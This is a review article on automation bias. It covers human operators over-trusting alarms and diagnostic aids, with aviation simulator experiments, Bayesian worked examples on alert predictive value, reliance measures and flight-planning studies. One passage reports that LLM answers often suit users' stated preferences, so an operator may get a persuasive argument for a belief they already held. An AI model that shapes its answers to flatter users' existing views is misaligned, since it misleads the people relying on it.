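# Automation bias: how uncertain alerts and AI diagnoses lead operators to the wrong explanation

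## What automation bias is and how it was first shown

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice, or the absence of it, more weight than the available evidence justifies. The advice may come from a cockpit warning, a hospital computer that suggests a diagnosis, or a chatbot. Psychologists who studied pilots named the tendency in the 1990s, and most of the terms used to describe it still come from their work.

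Suppose the level in a storage tank is falling, and the control room's alarm display lists a failed feed pump as the only cause. The gauge on the pump's outlet shows normal flow, which a failed pump cannot produce. A leak in the tank would explain both the falling level and the gauge reading. The operator starts the standby pump, and the tank keeps leaking. Gauges also fail, and the operator may have good reason to distrust this one. The bias lies in accepting the alarm's explanation without checking the gauge, or in explaining away the gauge's reading because the alarm display has already given a cause.

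### Errors, reliance and complacency

The alarm display is a decision aid, a system that gives a person alerts, diagnoses, predictions or recommendations but leaves the decision to that person. The operator who starts the standby pump commits an error of commission, which means acting on wrong automated advice despite contrary evidence. An error of omission is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. In the same control room, an operator would make this error by taking a blank display to mean that all is well while the level falls.

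Either error counts as bias only if contrary evidence was available to the operator. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) makes this condition part of the concept. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction shows automation bias if the instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if nothing contradicts it. The paper also distinguishes a weak form, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person knows of it and follows the system anyway. An operator who never looks at the flow gauge shows the weak form, while one who reads it and still starts the pump shows the strong form, which is harder to attribute to haste.

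Looking at the gauge is a form of verification, which means checking advice against evidence that does not depend on the system that gave it. If the alarm display and the gauge both take their figures from the same faulty sensor, their agreement does not confirm the advice. If the operator keeps working on the pump while the level drops further and the gauge holds steady, the problem has become fixation, the failure to revise an explanation as contrary evidence arrives.

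Over-reliance means accepting automated advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers need to measure both, because they can learn little from the overall share of advice that people accept. An operator who obeys every alarm never under-relies, but over-relies whenever an alarm is false. A warning label that makes operators more sceptical of all advice may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it can suggest that the only cause is an operator who trusts too much, which can lead managers to choose retraining or new procedures that don't address other causes. The objection is fair, and the term is safest when it describes what people do without implying why.

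A person using a decision aid still chooses the action, whereas a person monitoring an autopilot or automatic controller watches in case the machine acts wrongly. Automation complacency means monitoring or checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. It occurs mainly when people monitor automatic processes, but also with decision aids whenever people rely on the alarm instead of looking for problems themselves. An operator can be complacent for years without any visible error, as long as the system works.

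Researchers draw the line between complacency and automation bias in different places. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) attribute errors to automation bias when the system gives wrong advice and to complacency when it gives none. But either can lead an operator to miss a problem when the system gives no alert. An operator who has stopped checking a tank level is complacent. An operator who sees the level falling but assumes the display would have flagged anything serious shows automation bias, because they give too much weight to the lack of an alert.

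### From "Ironies of Automation" to misuse and disuse

Early concern focused on the operator's job of monitoring automation. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates everything possible. The operator must still do the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and must notice when the automation fails. Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring, because vigilance research had found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm system is faulty. Operators who have seen it work acceptably for a long time will not watch it closely. Making them keep a log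 does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's second argument applies directly to decision aids. A plant installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than the operator can, and do so faster. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to approve a decision it was considered too weak to make. Operators also lose skill, because following advice gives them no practice in working out the answer, and automating the easy parts of the job can make the hard parts harder. Bainbridge based these arguments mostly on earlier studies and on reasoning about the operator's task, and did not measure how often people follow a wrong instruction.

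Measurements followed in aviation. In a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues recount, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% shut the engine down, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Mosier and the social psychologist Linda Skitka developed the idea in a 1996 chapter, *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids*. In a 1998 paper, Mosier's group defined automation bias as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement" for vigilant information seeking. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and this one usually works because the aid is usually right.

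In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people use automation of all kinds and proposed a wider scheme. They called over-reliance "misuse" and said it can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They called neglect or under-use "disuse" and said false alarms commonly cause it. Designers often cause those false alarms by setting the alarm's threshold without considering the base rate, which is how often the condition occurs before any alert or test is taken into account. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give the example of paper mills that lost part of the benefit of automated controllers because some operators rejected them. Parasuraman and Riley used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate functions without regard for what happens to the people left in charge. That category moves some of the blame away from the operator, much as Bainbridge had done.

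### The experiment with and without an aid

The early findings left some doubt about whether automated aids caused the errors, since an operator who overlooked a gauge when an aid gave no alert might have overlooked it without the aid too. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA's Ames Research Center addressed this in an experiment published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported the main error rates. The underlying means come from Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA whose first study has the same design and error rates.

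Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid and half without. Each student used a joystick to hold a moving target in position, which took constant attention. The student also had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials, each lasting a little more than eight minutes. The aid was a message panel that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters correctly told the students who had it that the panel was not completely reliable and that their other instruments were always accurate.

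The panel gave correct prompts for 88 events. It gave no prompt for six others, which created chances for errors of omission. For another six, it gave recommendations that the gauges or the map contradicted, which created chances for errors of commission. The students without an aid faced the same events with no messages.

The aided students missed 41% of the events that the panel failed to flag, while the unaided students missed 3% of them. Both groups had the same events and instruments, so the difference can be attributed to the aid. When the panel gave a wrong instruction, the aided students followed it 65% of the time. Only one of them never followed a wrong instruction, and 23% followed all six.

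These students underestimated the panel. It caught 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were right, but on average they put both figures at about 81 or 82%. All of them correctly recalled that the gauges were accurate. Judging by what the students reported afterwards, an inflated opinion of the panel's accuracy cannot fully explain their errors. Skitka found more errors of both kinds among students who said that the panel had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map.

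The experiment was limited because the participants were students earning course credit, nothing was at stake, and the aid, which went wrong on 12 events in 100, was far less reliable than most cockpit equipment. Trained pilots might be less prone to the bias because they know their instruments better, or more prone because they have seen their warning systems proved right for years. Aviation Today describes a simulation in which experimenters gave pilots a false engine-fire message after reminding them of five other indicators of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

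### How an aid can raise the average and still cause errors

The aided students did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the students without an aid. But the aid helped on some events and hurt on others, depending on what the panel did.

| What the panel did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
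| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The entries for the silent events are calculated from the average numbers of misses. The bottom figure for wrong instructions in the unaided column is calculated by subtraction from that group's total.

With the aid, students gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the other twelve, which leaves the five-point advantage. If their behaviour had stayed the same, the advantage would have disappeared once the panel failed on roughly one event in five. This estimate is rough because people who meet more failures presumably grow more careful, and because the scoring was more lenient on the silent events, where any button press counted as noticing, than on the ordinary ones, where only the right button did.

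Such an average also treats every event as equally important. In a plant or an aircraft, the events the alarm system misses may well be the unusual and dangerous ones, and a few extra errors there can outweigh many small gains elsewhere. Safety plans often rely on the operator to catch what the aid misses. A backup as vigilant as the unaided students would have missed an average of 0.18 of the six unflagged events. The aided students missed 2.44, more than thirteen times as many. They had perfect instruments to check the panel against, but Skitka points out that their performance almost exactly matched the panel's own reliability of 88%.

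### How researchers describe the problem now

The definition has changed little since the aviation studies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe automation bias as over-relying on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. They list it among the risks to human autonomy because, they say, it discourages people from reasoning actively and checking. They suggest that people follow wrong advice because they overlook the signs of an error or because they consider the system better than their own judgement. These two explanations correspond fairly closely to the weak and strong forms that Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish.

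Later evidence covers a wider range of tasks. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence from AI-assisted medical diagnosis and from a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The effort finding fits the idea of a mental shortcut, and it suggests that a small interface change, such as adding a step to enter a correction, can alter how many errors go uncorrected. The size of the bias also appears to vary with the task and with how accountable people are for their decisions, so the 65% from the flight experiment can't be used to predict what a radiologist or a plant operator will do.

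A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model that produces text for assistants such as ChatGPT, can give reasons for a diagnosis, whereas the control-room alarm gave only a label. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites findings that explanations can increase over-reliance and that fluent help can leave people feeling strongly that they understand something when they have learned little. An LLM also responds to the user's account of the problem, and Bengio and colleagues note that its answer often suits the user's stated preferences. An operator who already suspects the pump may therefore get a well-written argument that the pump is at fault.

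## How far an uncertain alert should change an operator's mind

Anyone who wants to diagnose automation bias needs some idea of how much weight the advice deserves. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, supplies it. The rule combines the probability of a fault before the alert with how often the alert occurs when there is a fault and when there isn't. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given",

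P(fault | alert) = P(alert | fault) × P(fault) ÷ P(alert).

P(fault) is the base rate. P(alert) is the probability of any alert, true or false, so it equals P(alert | fault) × P(fault) + P(alert | no fault) × P(no fault). P(fault | alert) is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true.

### Why a good alarm can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a control-room alarm sounds for 95% of faults and for 5% of normal readings, and one reading in 100 comes from a fault. Out of 10,000 readings, 100 come from faults, and the alarm sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds for 495 of the 9,900 normal readings. So 95 of the 590 alerts, or about 16%, are true. An operator who hears that the alarm is "95% accurate" and assumes each alert is 95% likely to be true overestimates the chance of a fault about sixfold.

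Making the alarm more sensitive would barely help. If it sounded for all 100 faults, the share of true alerts would rise only to 17%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%. Most alerts come from normal readings because there are so many more of them than faults.

The alert is still strong evidence. It is 19 times as likely with a fault as without one, and it raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 16%. Whether the operator should act on it also depends on the consequences. With these figures, responding to every alert is worthwhile if missing a fault is more than about 5.2 times as harmful as responding unnecessarily. That is easily true of a reactor but may not be true of a packaging line. The absence of an alert is also informative, since only 5 of the 9,410 readings without one have a fault, or about one in 1,900.

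*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* applies the same reasoning to cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alerts. The positive predictive value therefore depends on the setting as well as the alarm, so a manufacturer can't state one value for every site. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) used a simulated alarm that caught 80% of faults and sounded in 40% of normal cases. Changing only the base rate of faults, from roughly 5% to 82%, raised the share of true alerts from 10% to 90%. If better maintenance reduces faults at a plant, a smaller share of its alarms will be true.

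### What a suggested diagnosis leaves open

Bayes' rule works the same way when an aid names one of several causes. Suppose a tank's level display shows a fall, and experience at the plant suggests starting probabilities, called priors, of 0.60 for a sensor fault, 0.30 for a leak and 0.10 for a valve failure. A diagnostic aid now displays "leak". It does so in 80% of real leaks, but also in 20% of sensor faults and 30% of valve failures.

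The operator multiplies the prior for each cause by the chance of getting that advice if that cause were the true one. This gives 0.12 for the sensor fault, 0.24 for the leak and 0.03 for the valve. Dividing each number by their sum, 0.39, gives the updated probability of each cause.

| Cause | Before the advice | Chance of the advice "leak" | After the advice | Chance of the second reading | After both |
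|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Leak | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Valve failure | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The probability of a leak has risen from 0.30 to 0.62, so a leak is now the most likely cause. An operator who looks for a leak first is using the advice well. But the other two causes still have a combined probability of 0.38, so an operator who rules them out will be wrong more than one time in three.

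The operator then reads a separate float gauge, which shows a normal level. That reading has a probability of 0.90 if the level sensor is faulty, 0.20 if the tank is leaking (a slow leak may not show yet) and 0.50 if a valve has failed. Multiplying and dividing as before makes the sensor fault the most likely explanation again, at 0.63, and lowers the probability of a leak to 0.28.

An operator who gave the advice too much weight would still be too confident in a leak after interpreting the contrary evidence correctly. If the word "leak" had raised that operator's confidence to 0.95, with the remaining 0.05 split between the other causes in the same proportion as before, then applying Bayes' rule correctly to the gauge reading would still put the probability of a leak at 0.82.

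The second update is also valid only if, once the cause is known, the aid's output gives no further information about what the gauge will show. A reading from the level sensor that the aid used fails this condition, because whatever distorted the aid's input also distorted the reading. The chances of the reading under each cause are then no longer 0.90, 0.20 and 0.50, and the operator would need the chances given that the aid has already displayed "leak".

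In the extreme case, a second screen takes the same sensor signal, runs the same calculation and also displays "leak". Once the first screen has displayed "leak", the second is certain to do so whatever the cause, so the correct multiplier is 1 for all three causes and the probability of a leak stays at 0.62. Counting the second screen as new evidence would mean multiplying by 0.20, 0.80 and 0.30 again, which would wrongly raise that probability to 0.85.

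### Where to set the threshold

Many alarms sound when a measurement crosses a limit. Engineers describe such alarms with signal detection theory, which treats how well an alarm distinguishes faults from normal readings separately from the threshold at which it sounds. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) point out in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that the designer usually chooses the threshold. Moving it trades misses against false alarms, and only a better sensor or algorithm can reduce both.

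The table shows the alarm from the first example at lower and higher thresholds, assuming that normal and faulty measurements scatter around their averages in the same bell-shaped pattern.

| Threshold | Faults missed, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 normal readings | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 | about 1,660 | 6% |
| As in the example | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| Higher | 20 | about 71 | 53% |

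Lowering the threshold catches four more faults and adds nearly 1,200 false alarms, or about 290 for each extra fault. A designer may accept that where a missed fault could kill someone. But the calculation holds only if operators respond to an alarm that is right 6% of the time just as they do to one that is right 16% of the time.

### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

Researchers describe how people respond to alerts using a distinction from Meyer's 2004 paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance means acting on an alert when it comes, and reliance means holding back from action or precautions as long as no alert comes. Meyer's "reliance" is narrower than the word in "over-reliance" because it covers only how people behave when there is no alert. Too much compliance leads to errors of commission, and too much reliance leads to errors of omission.

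Compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, and reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, which is the share of silences that are correct. For the alarm in the first example, these are 16% and 99.95%, so an operator could sensibly doubt every alert and still trust the silence.

People do not always treat them separately. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 32 students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while they watched a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some had no aid, and the others had a spoken alert that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The alert prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials, so 56% of its alerts were correct. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

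Students with the false-alarm version took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.82 seconds for students with no aid, and they distinguished failures from normal readings less accurately. Their joystick control was also worse while the alarm was silent, evidently because they kept watching the gauge, although the alarm never missed a failure. Misses had a narrower effect. Students whose aid missed 32 of the 40 failures watched the gauge more, but responded to the aid's alerts as quickly as students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is hard to ignore and lowers trust in the whole system, while a miss may go unnoticed. The experiment had only about eight students in each group, which is too few to settle the matter.

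Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover in four experiments with 256 participants, who ran a simulated chemical plant in which a red light marked a container as faulty and a green light passed it. Participants' trust in the green light depended on how accurate it was and did not fall as false red lights became more common. But the design made a spillover hard to detect, because the researchers varied the base rate of faults, which made green lights most accurate in the conditions where red lights were most often false. They describe this part of the work as exploratory, and whether false alarms damage trust in the absence of an alarm is still disputed.

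The damage to compliance is clearer, and it depends on whether people can check the alerts. In the first of Manzey's experiments, they could not. In the second half of the session, participants responded to about 16% of alerts when 10% were true, and to nearly all when 70% or more were true. Of the 35 participants whose alerts were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least nine alerts in ten. This is the "cry-wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms lead people to disregard true ones. Ignoring alerts was also the best policy for participants whose alerts were mostly false, because the experiment penalised responding to a false alert and ignoring a true one equally. Another 16 responded to some alerts and ignored others, although they could not tell which were true.

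The second experiment let participants open a display that showed whether a container was really faulty. Each check took them away from their other task for about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished, and participants checked most alerts even when nine in ten were false. They handled 98% of alerts correctly when 10% were true, but only 87% when 90% were true, because they often acted on the more reliable alarm without checking. Nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference. When participants were given a third task, however, they ignored most alerts when 10% were true and acted on most without checking when 70% were true.

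*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 real-world alerts that two aircraft were on course to come too close. It found no cry-wolf effect. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at centres with higher false-alert rates did not respond more slowly or less often to true ones. This may be because controllers can check the radar themselves, and they had often acted before the alert came. Just over half of these alerts were true, so the finding doesn't show that operators would respond as well to alarms that are right one time in six.

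Some people make the opposite mistake and keep responding to warnings that have no value. In Meyer's 2001 paper, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to non-valid ones until the end of the experiment. These warnings were hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the information participants were judging.

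### Measuring whether people rely on the right advice

An alarm's predictive value shows how much trust it deserves on average. To find out whether people trust it in the right cases, many researchers ask participants for a judgement, then show them the advice and ask again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this design.

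Two simple measures describe how far people move toward advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the advice. Weight of advice measures how far a person shifts a numerical estimate toward the advised figure. An operator who estimates a leak at 40 litres a minute, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has moved three-quarters of the way, a weight of 0.75. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that such measures describe reliance without showing whether it was appropriate. Whether a weight of 0.75 is too high or too low depends on how good the instrument is.

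Agreement with correct advice is not much better. *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that the person may have recognised good advice or may simply have held the same view already. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore counts only cases of initial disagreement, and uses two shares:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first judgements that the person corrects after right advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first judgements that the person keeps after wrong advice.

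A low score on relative AI reliance indicates under-reliance, and a low score on relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance. Suppose two operators each disagree with an aid 40 times. The aid is right in 30 of those cases and the operator in the other ten. Anna corrects 27 of her 30 errors but keeps only two of her ten right answers. Ben corrects 21 and keeps eight. Both end with 29 right answers, so accuracy does not distinguish them. Anna scores 0.90 for AI reliance and 0.20 for self-reliance, while Ben scores 0.70 and 0.80.

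Anna's scores alone don't show that she is the biased one. An operator who deferred to the aid in all 40 cases would get 30 right, one more than either of them, with a self-reliance score of zero. If nothing in a case helps the operator tell good advice from bad, always deferring is the rational policy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) accounts for this by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It separates the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. Training or a better display might reduce the second kind of loss, while an operator who merely follows advice too rarely may only need to know how accurate the aid is.

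*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applied the same two shares to advice from LLMs, using tasks that included questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each LSAT question has one correct answer, but Raees and Papangelis observe that much of what generative systems produce has no fixed right answer, and that researchers have barely begun to adapt the measures to such output.

The judgement-first design also changes the situation it measures. A person who has already committed to an answer has a reason to defend it, whereas a control-room alarm usually arrives before the operator has formed a view. In that advice-first setting, researchers have no first judgement to score, so they have to compare groups of people instead.

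### What the comparison group can show

Suppose people diagnose 85% of cases correctly with right advice and 60% with wrong advice. The 25-point gap shows that the quality of the advice matters, but not whether the wrong advice did any harm. If people with no advice also get 60%, wrong advice did no harm and right advice raised accuracy by 25 points. If they get 85% without advice, right advice didn't help and wrong advice lowered accuracy by 25 points. Only a group without advice can distinguish these cases, which is the central issue in a dispute over the control group in Qazi and colleagues' trial of physicians using an LLM.

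Skitka's flight experiment included a group that worked without the automated aid. Dixon and colleagues used a similar group to show that an alarm prone to false alerts was worse than no alarm.

People given right advice and people given wrong advice both spend time reading it and know that a machine is involved, so a difference between the two groups comes from the content of the advice. An experiment that also includes a group given no advice can estimate the harm of wrong advice, the benefit of right advice and the gap between them.

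### Why repeated use complicates the comparison

People change as they use an aid, so its effect may differ between the first day and the third month. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They split the overall effect at any moment into an immediate effect, the aid's effect on a first-time user, and a habituation effect, the further change from having used it all along.

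Suppose doctors who have never used an aid get 80% of cases right in the third month, doctors who receive it for the first time that month get 86%, and doctors who have had it throughout get 78%. The immediate effect is a gain of six points, the habituation effect is a loss of eight, and the overall effect is a loss of two. A one-day experiment would have found only the gain. If regular users then lose the aid and get 76%, they are four points worse than doctors who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference the skilling effect, and a negative value suggests people have lost skill.

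These changes can spoil a comparison with no advice. Many trials randomise each case, so that the same doctor has the aid for one patient and not for the next. The unaided cases then come from people whom the aid has already influenced, and the aided cases come from people who have used it less than they would in everyday practice. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, users agree with the aid more often the more they have used it. Over a long trial, the estimate of the aid's effect on accuracy then falls short by

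(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × b,

where p is the share of cases with the aid, a is the aid's accuracy, and b is the rise in agreement between a new user and a constant one. If half the cases have the aid, it is right 90% of the time and agreement rises by 20 percentage points, the trial understates the benefit of constant use by eight points. The direction may look odd for a model of growing automation bias. It arises because agreeing more often with an aid that is usually right raises average accuracy, even though users also accept more of its errors. If users instead tire of false alerts and start ignoring the aid, the same trial overstates the benefit.

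Comparisons between right and wrong advice have a similar weakness, because the measured harm can depend partly on the order of the cases. People remember errors, and Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which early mistakes by an algorithm made users sceptical later. Participants who receive wrong advice at the start may therefore reject right advice afterwards, while those who first receive a long run of good advice may not expect the same error.

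They propose randomising people instead of cases. Some always have the aid, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. This requires a larger trial. In their simulations of growing automation bias, this design estimated the overall effect more accurately than randomising cases only with at least about 175 decision-makers when past use had a strong influence, and about 3,700 when it had a weak one. The method also assumes that the aid stays the same throughout and gives a single recommendation. An LLM's answers change with the user's prompts and accumulated context, so both the person and the advice may change during the trial.

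## How one suggested answer narrows the search for others

In the tank example, Bayes' rule showed how much a display reading "leak" should change an operator's belief in a leak, a sensor fault or a failed valve. But the rule works only if the operator already has all three causes in mind. It does not describe how an operator thinks of possible causes or chooses which gauge to check next, and a suggested answer can influence both. The suggestion tends to become the first hypothesis, and it then affects which data the operator views and how they interpret unclear cues. If they find a problem with an alternative, the suggestion is still on the screen to fall back on.

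### A flight-planning tool with three levels of help

Airline pilots went through most of these steps in an experiment that Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*. When a storm moves across a planned route, the crew has to find another one in flight, balancing safety, fuel, time and the passengers' comfort. The researchers built a tool that drew routes over maps of the current and forecast weather and calculated fuel use and arrival times. Thirty commercial pilots, with an average of 9,300 flying hours, each used one of three versions, ten pilots to a version:

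- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a detour by clicking from one navigation point to the next, and the computer filled in altitudes, fuel and times.
- In the request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the pilot had both of these functions, but the computer also displayed a detour as soon as the case opened. It chose one that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

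Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud. The tool treated the weather forecast as certain, so it could recommend a route that was safe only if the storms moved exactly as predicted, and this weakness mattered in one of the cases.

### The suggestion becomes the starting point

Anchoring is the pull of an initial figure or answer on later judgements. In the best-known demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Moving towards a decision aid's answer is often sensible because, unlike the wheel's number, it usually carries some information. A suggested route or diagnosis also anchors people in a different way,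 because they start by judging it when they might otherwise have started by asking what the options were.

In the first flight-planning case, a line of thunderstorms lay across a route from the Portland area to a destination near Chicago, and the computer's detour passed to the north. Four of the ten pilots using the sketching version worked out routes both north and south of the storm. None of the 20 pilots using the other two versions did, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

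The sketching pilots also looked more closely at the northern route. At one navigation point they had to either stay north or start turning towards the destination. To click on the next point they had to view a detailed map, which showed that the shorter leg ran close to the forecast storm. Several then asked what would happen if the storm moved further north than predicted, and six of the ten chose a wider detour than the computer's. Most of the pilots who received a finished route checked it on the national map, where it appeared to clear the weather. Half of those with the automatic version never displayed the network of air routes.

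Both detours were reasonable, so accepting the computer's detour did no harm. But pilots who used the suggestion skipped the step at which they would have noticed that the forecast might be wrong. The suggestion affected how much detail they examined more than which kinds of weather data they opened. Smith and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in how many pilots looked at fronts, radar or winds.

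In the second case, the narrower search helped. Detours north and south of a storm were almost equally long, but the southern one had headwinds, used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the ten sketching pilots did not open the wind map, and four of the ten chose the southern route. Seven of the ten pilots with the request version did not open the map, but nine of the ten flew north because the computer offered a northern route. The tool searched for the shortest route within the pilot's limits, so it was partly luck that this route also had better winds.

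### Unclear cues take on the meaning the suggestion gives them

Once someone has a hypothesis, later evidence can seem to support it more than it does. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson to list four conditions that strengthen this bias: a firm commitment to the belief, evidence ambiguous enough to read either way, a source that seems credible, and a wish to reach a particular conclusion. A normally reliable warning system seems credible, and a crowded instrument panel can make the evidence ambiguous.

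Pilots have become more vulnerable to this as cockpits have filled with electronics. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, contrasts early pilots, who judged their position from landmarks and the look of the ground, with modern crews, who often cannot see outside and must instead check that their displays agree with one another. She attributes many, perhaps most, errors of judgement in electronic cockpits to a failure to notice the one item that doesn't fit the rest. That item is easy to miss because the displays layer information and change what they show with the selected mode, so a pilot who has received a warning may have to search for the reading that contradicts it.

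The false engine-fire message that Aviation Today described, which nearly all the pilots obeyed, came from a simulator experiment that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998 as *Automation Bias*. All the pilots had trained on highly automated aircraft. When they explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" signs of fire that were not present but that the warning had led them to expect.

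Such accounts can't show when the mistake happened. A pilot may have misread a normal gauge during the flight, or checked no gauge and filled in a reason later, when asked for one. These mistakes would need different remedies, since a clearer gauge would help only a pilot who looked at it. In both cases, an investigator should check a crew's statement that other instruments confirmed the alarm against the recorded data, even if the crew is sincere.

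Mosier and colleagues also tried to make pilots more careful by holding some of them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation against other cues more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link after the experiment, and it may mean only that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments.

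### The suggestion wins when its rival fails a test

Smith and colleagues designed their third case so that the computer's first suggestion would be bad. Thunderstorms with tops of up to 43,000 feet were scattered along a route from Cheyenne to San Antonio, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. The automatic version displayed an eastern detour that ran between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two could easily have merged around the aircraft. A western detour was safer, although part of it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes. The request version gave the eastern route to pilots who asked for no turbulence or rain, and the western one to those who accepted a little of each.

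The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group worked out detours in more than one direction in each case, and how many chose the poor eastern route in the third case.

| Version | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Chose the poor route in Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Request | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Automatic | 0 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

In the third case, the pilots with the automatic suggestion explored more than anyone else and still chose the poor route most often. One of them compared the suggested route with the original flight plan before looking at the weather. He then sketched a western detour, but rejected it after seeing moderate turbulence forecast up to 29,000 feet over its last third, and took the suggested route. In the interview afterwards, he said he would prefer to go west. A pilot with the request version found turbulence on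 a similar western route and raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it.

The pilot who went east had used a shortcut called elimination by aspects, which Tversky described in 1972. A person using it picks one feature, discards every option that fails on it, and repeats this with other features until one option remains. This saves effort and works well when the chosen feature is decisive, but the person never weighs a fault in one option against a worse fault in another. The pilot rejected the western route because of turbulence and did not test the eastern route as strictly for storm risk. Several others with the automatic version did the same. They did not look for a third route, and none showed signs of having considered that the forecast around the eastern route might be wrong.

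Doctors call a similar error premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before adequately checking the alternatives. It can happen even after someone considers a second possibility, as these pilots did before ending their search when it didn't seem to fit. Similarly, a doctor who sees a computer's suggestion of pneumonia might consider a blood clot in the lung, notice that one typical sign is missing, and return to pneumonia without checking which of its typical signs are also missing.

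Smith and colleagues reject "overreliance" as a shallow label that doesn't explain the poor choices, because nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group had generated and assessed alternatives. This finding counts against any account in which people simply obey the machine, and Alberdi et al. objected to the word on similar grounds. It is weaker evidence that the pilots searched thoroughly, because the suggested route presumably counted as one direction, so a pilot who tried only one other route would be among the nine.

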